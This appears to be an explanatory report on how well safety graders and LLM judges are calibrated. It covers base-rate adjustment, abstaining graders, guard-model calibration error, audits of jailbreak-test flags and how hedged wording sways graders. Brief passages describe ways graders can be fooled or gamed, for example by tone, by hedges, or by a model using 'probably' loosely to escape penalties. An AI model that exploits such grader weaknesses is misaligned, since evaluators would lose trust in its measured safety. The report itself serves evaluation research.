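Developers often calibrate a grader on a set with many harmful replies, because a random sample contains too few to learn from. Suppose half the replies in the calibration set are harmful, and the grader gives each reply either a 90% or a 10% probability of being harmful. It gives 90% to nine in ten harmful replies and to one in ten harmless ones, so it is perfectly calibrated on that set.

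The developers now use the grader on 1,000 ordinary replies, of which 10 are harmful. It gives a 90% probability of being harmful to 9 of the harmful replies and to 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Only 9 of those 108 replies are harmful, so the probability should be about 8%.

The general rule is easiest to apply to odds. When only the base rate changes, the developers multiply the grader's odds by the new base-rate odds and divide by the old ones. Here the grader's odds are 9 to 1, the old base-rate odds are 1 to 1, and the new ones are 1 to 99. The result is odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of 1/12. The rule also applies when the base rate rises. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a content-safety classifier trained when 20% of posts were unsafe and still in use when the share had risen to 35%. A prediction of 50% should then become 68%.

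Without this adjustment, averaging the probabilities for the 1,000 ordinary replies gives a rate of 18.6% when the true rate is 1%. Counting the replies with a probability above 50% gives 10.8%. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, recovers the true rate, since (0.108 − 0.1)/0.8 = 1%. Lee and colleagues stress this advantage of the correction. The share of harmful replies that a grader flags need not depend on how common harmful replies are, but the share of flagged replies that are harmful does. Landesberg and Narayan confirmed the advantage in data where 30% of the calibration pairs had a positive label, against 51% of the test pairs. Averaging was 14 points too low, while the correction was off by less than a point.

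Adjusting the probabilities requires the new base rate, which is what the developers want to know. One solution is to guess the base rate, adjust the probabilities, use their average as the next guess, and repeat. For the 1,000 ordinary replies, a first guess of 50% leads to estimates of 18.6%, then 9.5%, and eventually 1%. According to *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), this procedure's guarantee doesn't hold when the original probabilities are miscalibrated. In a simulation, its estimates got worse as calibration got worse, but they stayed much closer to the true rate than unadjusted estimates did.

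The correction works only if the grader's error rates on harmful and harmless replies stay the same from one set of replies to another, while the average works only if the share of harmful replies at each stated probability does. In the comparison of two models, the probabilities stayed accurate but the error rates changed, so averaging was right and using the same correction for both models was wrong. When only the base rate changes, the error rates stay the same but the probabilities become inaccurate, so the correction is right and averaging is wrong. If a new model also writes a different kind of harmful reply, both methods can fail.

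The grader's outputs alone can't show which case applies. Landesberg and Narayan recommend labelling 50 to 200 replies from each new model and checking whether the calibrated scores are right on average. In their main experiment, this check showed that the calibrated scores overstated the quality of a deliberately unhelpful model by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The check is less useful for detecting small errors. With the grader in the 1,000-reply example, a check of 200 replies would have a margin of error of about 2.6 points, nearly half the true rate.

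### Graders that may abstain

A calibrated grader makes errors on hard items only if it has to give a verdict on them, so some evaluators let it abstain. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, set the threshold for abstaining so that the error rate among the verdicts the grader does give stays below a chosen cap. They use labelled items as follows:

1. For each possible threshold, count the verdicts that the grader would give and how many would be wrong.
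2. Calculate an upper limit on the true error rate, with 95% confidence, using an exact method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934.
3. Choose the threshold that allows the most verdicts while keeping this limit below the cap.

The upper limit matters because a low error count may be luck. If 5 of 100 verdicts are wrong, the limit is about 10.2%, so the threshold fails a cap of 10%. Strict caps need many labelled verdicts. Even if the grader makes no errors, it takes 59 to support a cap of 5% and 299 to support a cap of 1%.

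Badshah and colleagues used small language models to judge answers to factual questions without seeing the correct answers. If a judge was too uncertain, the system searched the web and let it try again, and the judge abstained only if it was still too uncertain. Average error rates stayed at or below the cap in every combination of judge, answering model and dataset. The share of items with a verdict (the coverage) varied enormously. These are the results for Qwen3-8B judging answers from the same model:

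| Cap on errors | Coverage on TriviaQA | Coverage on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 0% |
| 10% | 63% | 4% |
| 15% | 91% | 49% |
| 20% | 100% | 74% |
| 25% | 100% | 96% |

Web search accounted for much of this coverage. Without it, coverage at a cap of 20% was 59% on TriviaQA and 5% on HotpotQA.

The proof covers a threshold that the evaluators fix in advance, but the method searches through many thresholds and picks the best, which weakens the guarantee. Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that allows for the search. In the main results, another language model that could see the reference answers decided which verdicts counted as errors, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that model's labels.

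A grader can also meet a cap on its overall error rate while missing every harmful reply, if harmful replies are rare. In the example, a grader that called all 1,000 replies harmless would be wrong on only 6% of them, which is within a cap of 10%. Safety evaluators would need a separate cap on missed harmful replies, and enough labelled harmful replies to test whether the grader meets it.

### What happens to the rate when hard items disappear

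Suppose the grader in the example abstains on the 80 replies to which it gives a 30% probability. It calls the 900 replies at 2% harmless and the 20 at 90% harmful. Of its 920 verdicts, 20 (2.2%) are wrong, compared with 44 of 1,000 (4.4%) if it had to judge every reply.

The harm rate becomes less accurate if the developers leave out the 80 replies at 30%. The grader flags 20 of the remaining 920, or 2.2%. Averaging the probabilities gives 3.9%, which is correct for those 920 replies but well below the 6% for the full set. The second model has no replies at 30%, so its rate stays at 4.6%, and the first model now looks safer even though the developers averaged calibrated probabilities. A model that gives more ambiguous replies can look safer because the grader gives no verdict on them.

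Some evaluations lose items in this way unintentionally. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a paper on a small Portuguese-language model, reports that its judge, Claude, refused to score two of the six safety items in a benchmark, whichever model had answered. The published average covered only the other four, and the original report did not disclose this. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another declined none of them. Rewording the prompt could also change whether a judge answered, so two evaluations with slightly different prompts might leave out different items.

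*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) lets judges answer "N/A" and reports the share of items they exclude next to the scores. Readers can see how much is missing, but not how it would change the result. JudgeSense adds worst-case bounds. In the example, about 36 of the 920 remaining replies are harmful, so the rate for all 1,000 must lie between 3.6%, if none of the missing 80 are harmful, and 11.6%, if all of them are. The developers can narrow that range by having people label the missing replies, or a random sample of them. If people label all 80 and find 24 harmful, the total is about 60 harmful replies in 1,000, which gives the correct rate of 6%.

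## How well calibrated safety graders are in practice

Real safety graders are usually overconfident, unlike the perfectly calibrated grader in most of these examples. Researchers have mostly studied this in guard models, which are language models trained to label a user's request or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. A guard model gives its verdict as a word, so researchers get its confidence by taking the probabilities it gave to "safe" and "unsafe" and rescaling them to add up to 1. They then calculate the expected calibration error (ECE) by comparing this confidence with how often the verdicts are right.

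### Guard models

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks. The average ECE ranged from 14% to 29% on requests and from 11% to 28% on replies. For several guards, most verdicts had a confidence above 90%.

Accurate verdicts didn't guarantee good calibration. On requests designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards, a guard called WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 35%. F1 combines the share of unsafe items caught with the share of flags that are right. Calibration also depended on which chatbot had written the reply. One guard's ECE was 3% on replies from Qwen and 30% on replies from Solar, though both sets were small.

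Part of the problem is that guards often judge the request when they should be judging the reply. Liu and colleagues replaced the replies with a single space, which is harmless whatever the user asked. Three versions of Meta's Llama Guard gave this blank reply about a 63% chance of being safe after safe requests, but between 16% and 29% after unsafe ones. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) paired the same 250 safe replies with safe requests and then with unsafe ones. When the requests were unsafe, the share of replies flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard. It hardly changed for two guards that have separate instructions for judging replies.

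Lek and colleagues also measured the calibration of 12 existing guards and a new one of their own. Average ECE ranged from 9% to 26%, with the new guard lowest. These figures are not good evidence of progress since 2024, although they look a little better than that year's. WildGuard's ECE on OpenAI's moderation benchmark was 34% in the 2024 study and 21% in the later one, and its ECE on the ToxicChat benchmark was 20% in the first and 8% in the second. The guard was the same, so the difference must come from how the researchers ran the tests.

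Llama Guard 4 had an ECE of 13% and a Brier score of 0.13, both near the middle of the group, but its average log loss was 1.69. Every other guard scored below 0.65, and a guard that always reported 50% would have scored 0.69. Llama Guard 4 must therefore have been almost certain of some wrong answers, which log loss penalises much more heavily than the Brier score does.

### General-purpose models as graders

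Many evaluators prompt an ordinary language model to act as the grader. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six open models, small by current standards, on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks.

| Model | Wrong verdicts | ECE | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14% | 13% | 19% | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17% | 17% | 27% | 8% |
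| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 20% | 15% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 26% | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32% | 13% | 10% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 37% | 85% | 8% |

For the first three models, the ECE is almost equal to the error rate, as it would be for a grader that always reported 100% confidence. OLMo had one of the lowest ECEs but missed more than half of the harmful items, so a low ECE is a poor reason to choose a grader.

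Hu also calculated ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. Llama's was 3% on the harmful items and 73% on the harmless ones. This split shows which way a grader errs, but it is not a fair test of calibration because it sorts items by outcome.

In Hu's study, temperature scaling reduced every model's ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and a temperature of 9.0 turns a confidence of 99.9999% into about 82%. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the same method lowered a guard's average ECE by at most about 3 percentage points, and raised one guard's from 11% to 14.5%. The results probably differ because Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on one benchmark and applied it to the others, whereas Hu fitted it on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half. The method works well when developers have labelled examples that resemble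 the replies they want to grade.

Liu and colleagues also tried a correction that needs no labelled examples. It divides a guard's probabilities by those it gives a blank input, to remove any general bias towards "safe" or "unsafe". This helped most guards on requests, but on replies it raised the ECE of the best-calibrated guard from 11% to 33%.

Temperature scaling doesn't change which of a grader's verdicts have the lowest confidence, so it can't improve the choice of items to pass to a person. In Hu's test, handing over the least confident half lowered the error rate on the remaining items from 14% to 4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo.

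All four dedicated guards that Hu tested raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average. On benchmarks that didn't overlap with their training data, the guards' ECE averaged 13%, compared with about 20% for the general-purpose models. But Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of the harmful items. ShieldGemma missed 50%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

Some graders produce no useful range of probabilities. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guards for images and text. One gives only a label, and its ECE was 4.3% before temperature scaling and 1.5% afterwards. The other reasons before it answers, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1, presumably because the reasoning had already determined the verdict. This leaves developers almost no room to reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. When false alarms were limited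 to 1% of harmless items, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful ones.

Evaluators can also ask a grader to state its confidence. In Hu's test, confidence stated on a scale of 1 to 10 was better calibrated than internal probabilities for all six models, but worse at identifying their errors. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) also found stated confidence better calibrated when seven models marked students' science answers. The average ECE was 17% for stated confidence, 24% for internal probabilities and 23% for agreement among five repeated verdicts.

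The graders were right on only about three quarters of the answers, but 86% of their stated and internal confidences were above 80%. With errors capped at 10%, the larger models could use their stated confidence to mark between 4% and 31% of the answers, depending on the dataset. The graders were marking schoolwork with a marking scheme, so the exact figures may not apply to safety grading.

### An audit of flagged replies

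*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested graders on replies that a grader had already flagged, since those replies determine the outcome of an attack test. The researchers attacked four open models with 100 harmful requests and had a grader called StrongREJECT score the replies from 0 to 1. People then labelled 6,642 replies that had scored above 0.5. They used a five-point scale from outright refusal to full compliance, and the researchers counted labels of 3 or more as harmful.

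The paper reports 1,437 harmful replies and 5,205 harmless ones, but gives their shares as 78% and 22%. The percentages are probably swapped, because the counts imply the reverse and fit the paper's remark that higher harm ratings were rarer. If the counts are right, nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags were false alarms.

The researchers then tested four other graders on a subset of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Random guessing would give 50%. A different threshold wouldn't have helped much. For one grader judging replies from Llama 3.1 8B, the chance that a harmful reply scored higher than a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the type of attack.

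The graders' near-chance results apply to the replies in this test, not to all replies. Most attacks fail, but StrongREJECT had already screened out ordinary refusals, so the graders got no credit for recognising them. The harmless replies that remained had all misled StrongREJECT, and graders tend to make the same mistakes. On replies that the other three graders all got wrong, one grader's accuracy fell from its usual 54% to 17%. Even when the graders nearly all agreed, they were not reliably right.

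Evaluators count a flagged reply as a successful attack, so graders need to be accurate on flagged replies in particular. The audit can't show how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the replies it didn't flag.

### Choosing the worst of thousands of replies

Some attack tests make up to 10,000 attempts at each request and keep the reply that a grader scores as most harmful. This selects for the grader's mistakes as well as for harmful replies. If a grader wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless replies, it will raise about ten false alarms in 10,000 harmless replies, and the chance that it raises none is about 1 in 22,000. Evaluators who count a single flag as a success will therefore almost certainly record one against a model that never gave a harmful reply. Even if one of the 10,000 replies is harmful, the grader will also flag about ten harmless ones, and one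 of those may score highest.

A grader calibrated on this pool of replies would not have this problem. 95% of the replies it scored at 95% would be harmful, and if the attempts were independent, a highest-scoring reply with a score of 95% would also have a 95% chance of being harmful. But if developers calibrated the grader on a set in which half the items were harmful, and only one reply in 10,000 is harmful in use, a score of 90% corresponds to a less than 0.1% chance of harm after adjusting for the base rate.

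*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies to each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag has a 22% chance of being right, ten flagged replies have a 92% chance of including at least one harmful reply. That calculation assumes independent errors, but a grader that wrongly flags one reply to a request may well wrongly flag the others.

### Mistaking a warning for dangerous advice

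False alarms can also dominate an evaluation without such extreme selection. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied models that give advice on subjects such as health and finance based on documents, some of which are deliberately misleading. Three versions of Qwen2.5 graded the advice for danger, and two people labelled a sample of 194 replies. The last column below is calculated from the published rates.

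| Grader | Replies marked dangerous | Safe replies marked dangerous | Share of flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 41% | 38% | about 79% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 55% | 50% | about 77% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 32% | 24% | about 64% |
| People | 15% | | |

The graders' main mistake was to mark a reply as dangerous when it discussed a risk but declined to give the harmful advice. People could easily tell the difference. On the 45 replies that two people both labelled, they agreed 96% of the time about which were dangerous.

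The two smaller graders' rankings of the models had little in common with the human ranking, so these graders weren't simply overstating every model's rate by the same factor. The smallest grader also gave a misleading result about the effect of instructing models to reconcile conflicting evidence before giving advice. With this instruction, Mistral-7B's danger rate rose from 18% to 57% by the grader's verdicts but went from 6% to 5% by human labels. Yu and colleagues treat the automated rates as upper bounds and check their main claims against human labels. The experiment doesn't show how a current frontier model would do as the grader.

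### When people disagree about the label

All these studies treat human labels as the truth, but people often disagree about hard items, and researchers tend to leave those items out. Hu excluded statements that people rated in the middle of a toxicity scale, and Lek and colleagues excluded controversial requests from a test of false alarms. The calibration they measured therefore applies mainly to clearer cases.

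Suppose a grader knows that 60% of qualified reviewers would call a reply harmful. The probability the grader should report depends on how the evaluators will choose the reply's label.

| Label used for scoring | Best report |
|---|---|
| The vote of one random reviewer | 60% |
| The majority vote of five random reviewers | 68% |
| The majority vote of 101 random reviewers | 98% |
| The majority view of all reviewers | 100% |

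If developers train a grader with a proper score on individual votes, it scores best by reporting the share of votes for "harmful". If they train it on majority labels, it scores best by reporting the chance that the majority will vote "harmful". A grader that reports either one perfectly will look miscalibrated to evaluators who expect the other.

The choice also changes the harm rate, even when reviewers' opinions stay the same. Suppose 40% of reviewers would call each of 100 replies harmful. If the evaluators average the vote shares, the harm rate is 40%. If they count majority verdicts from panels of five, they will expect about 32 harmful replies. With a large enough panel, they will find none.

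If a written policy has an answer that careful reviewers would eventually agree on, their disagreements are mostly mistakes, and the majority label is the better target. If reviewers disagree because they have different values, the vote share is the better target, because a majority label hides a minority that may be almost as large. Evaluators can also work out the majority label from the exact vote share, but not the reverse.

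A grader's report of 50% could mean that raters are evenly split, or that they all agree but the grader can't predict their verdict, so evaluators should keep several separate votes on each reply.

### Forced choices between research proposals

Judging research is harder still. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. To make the labels firmer, the researchers discussed their disagreements, and the test used only the judgements they marked as strongly confident. Even on the resulting 92 pairs, estimated human agreement was just 77%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 60%.

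Guessing at random on 92 pairs would give a score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so Fable's 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side in *TASTE* had made much effort, estimating that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model had used very little text to reason.

Forcing a choice also makes a guess look the same as a confident answer. Asking for a probability on each pair would distinguish a model that is 55% confident from one that is equally accurate but 95% confident.

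It also helps to check whether a model's choices are stable. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) does this with 80 choices between future research directions, controlling for option order. It separates consistent disagreement with a paper's authors from unstable choices. Either could produce a low score, but only consistent disagreement suggests that the model has a different view of what makes good research.

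### How graders treat hedged answers

Graders also have to mark answers that express uncertainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) asked five language models to mark another model's answers right or wrong, given the question and a reference answer. The researchers added confident phrases or hedges such as "I'm not sure" without changing the answers themselves. These are the results for two of the graders on answers from GPT-4.

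| Grader | Wording | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Plain | 95% | 53% |
| Llama 3 8B | Confident | 90% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | Hedged | 48% | 13% |
| Llama 3 70B | Plain | 95% | 32% |
| Llama 3 70B | Confident | 94% | 26% |
| Llama 3 70B | Hedged | 92% | 24% |

Suppose a model is 70% sure of its answer. With the smaller grader, it has about an 82% chance of getting credit if it states the answer plainly and 37% if it hedges. With the larger grader, the chances are 76% and 71%. Accuracy scoring already gives a model no reason to abstain, and a grader like the smaller one is also less likely to credit a right answer if the model expresses doubt. Developers who train or select models with such a grader will favour plain assertion, which did better than both hedging and emphatic confidence.

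In comparisons between two models, adding hedges to the stronger model's answers made these graders switch to the weaker model's answers more than 30% of the time. The hedges didn't affect human judges, and they shouldn't have affected the graders, which had the reference answer. A grader without one might have some reason to treat a hedge as a warning, because models may hedge more when they are wrong.

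The effect was smaller in larger graders, so it may be small in current frontier models. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a 2025 study by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which changing only the tone shifted safety graders' preferences by up to 98%.

If a test measures only accuracy, the grader should mark "probably X" the same as "X", so hedging doesn't affect the score. If the test penalizes errors, "probably X" doesn't show whether the model's confidence is high enough to justify answering, so the test should require the model to either commit to X or abstain.

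A proper scoring rule can reward hedging. If "probably X" is read as 70% confidence in X, the Brier penalty is 0.09 when X is right and 0.49 when it is wrong. A plain "X", read as 100% confidence, gets a penalty of 0 or 1. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 with the hedge and 0.30 without it. Evaluators need to fix the meaning of "probably" in advance or ask for a number. If they set its meaning afterwards to match how often the model's "probably" answers were right, a model could use the word for answers with a 20% chance of being right and receive no penalty for misleading language.

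A hedge helps the reader judge how far to trust a factual claim, but in a safety evaluation it doesn't necessarily make a reply less harmful. Dangerous instructions may be just as useful with "this will probably work" in front of them. The labelling scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts a reply as harmful if it largely complies with a harmful request while expressing doubts. A grader judging how much dangerous help a reply gives should therefore ignore a hedge unless it makes the help less usable.
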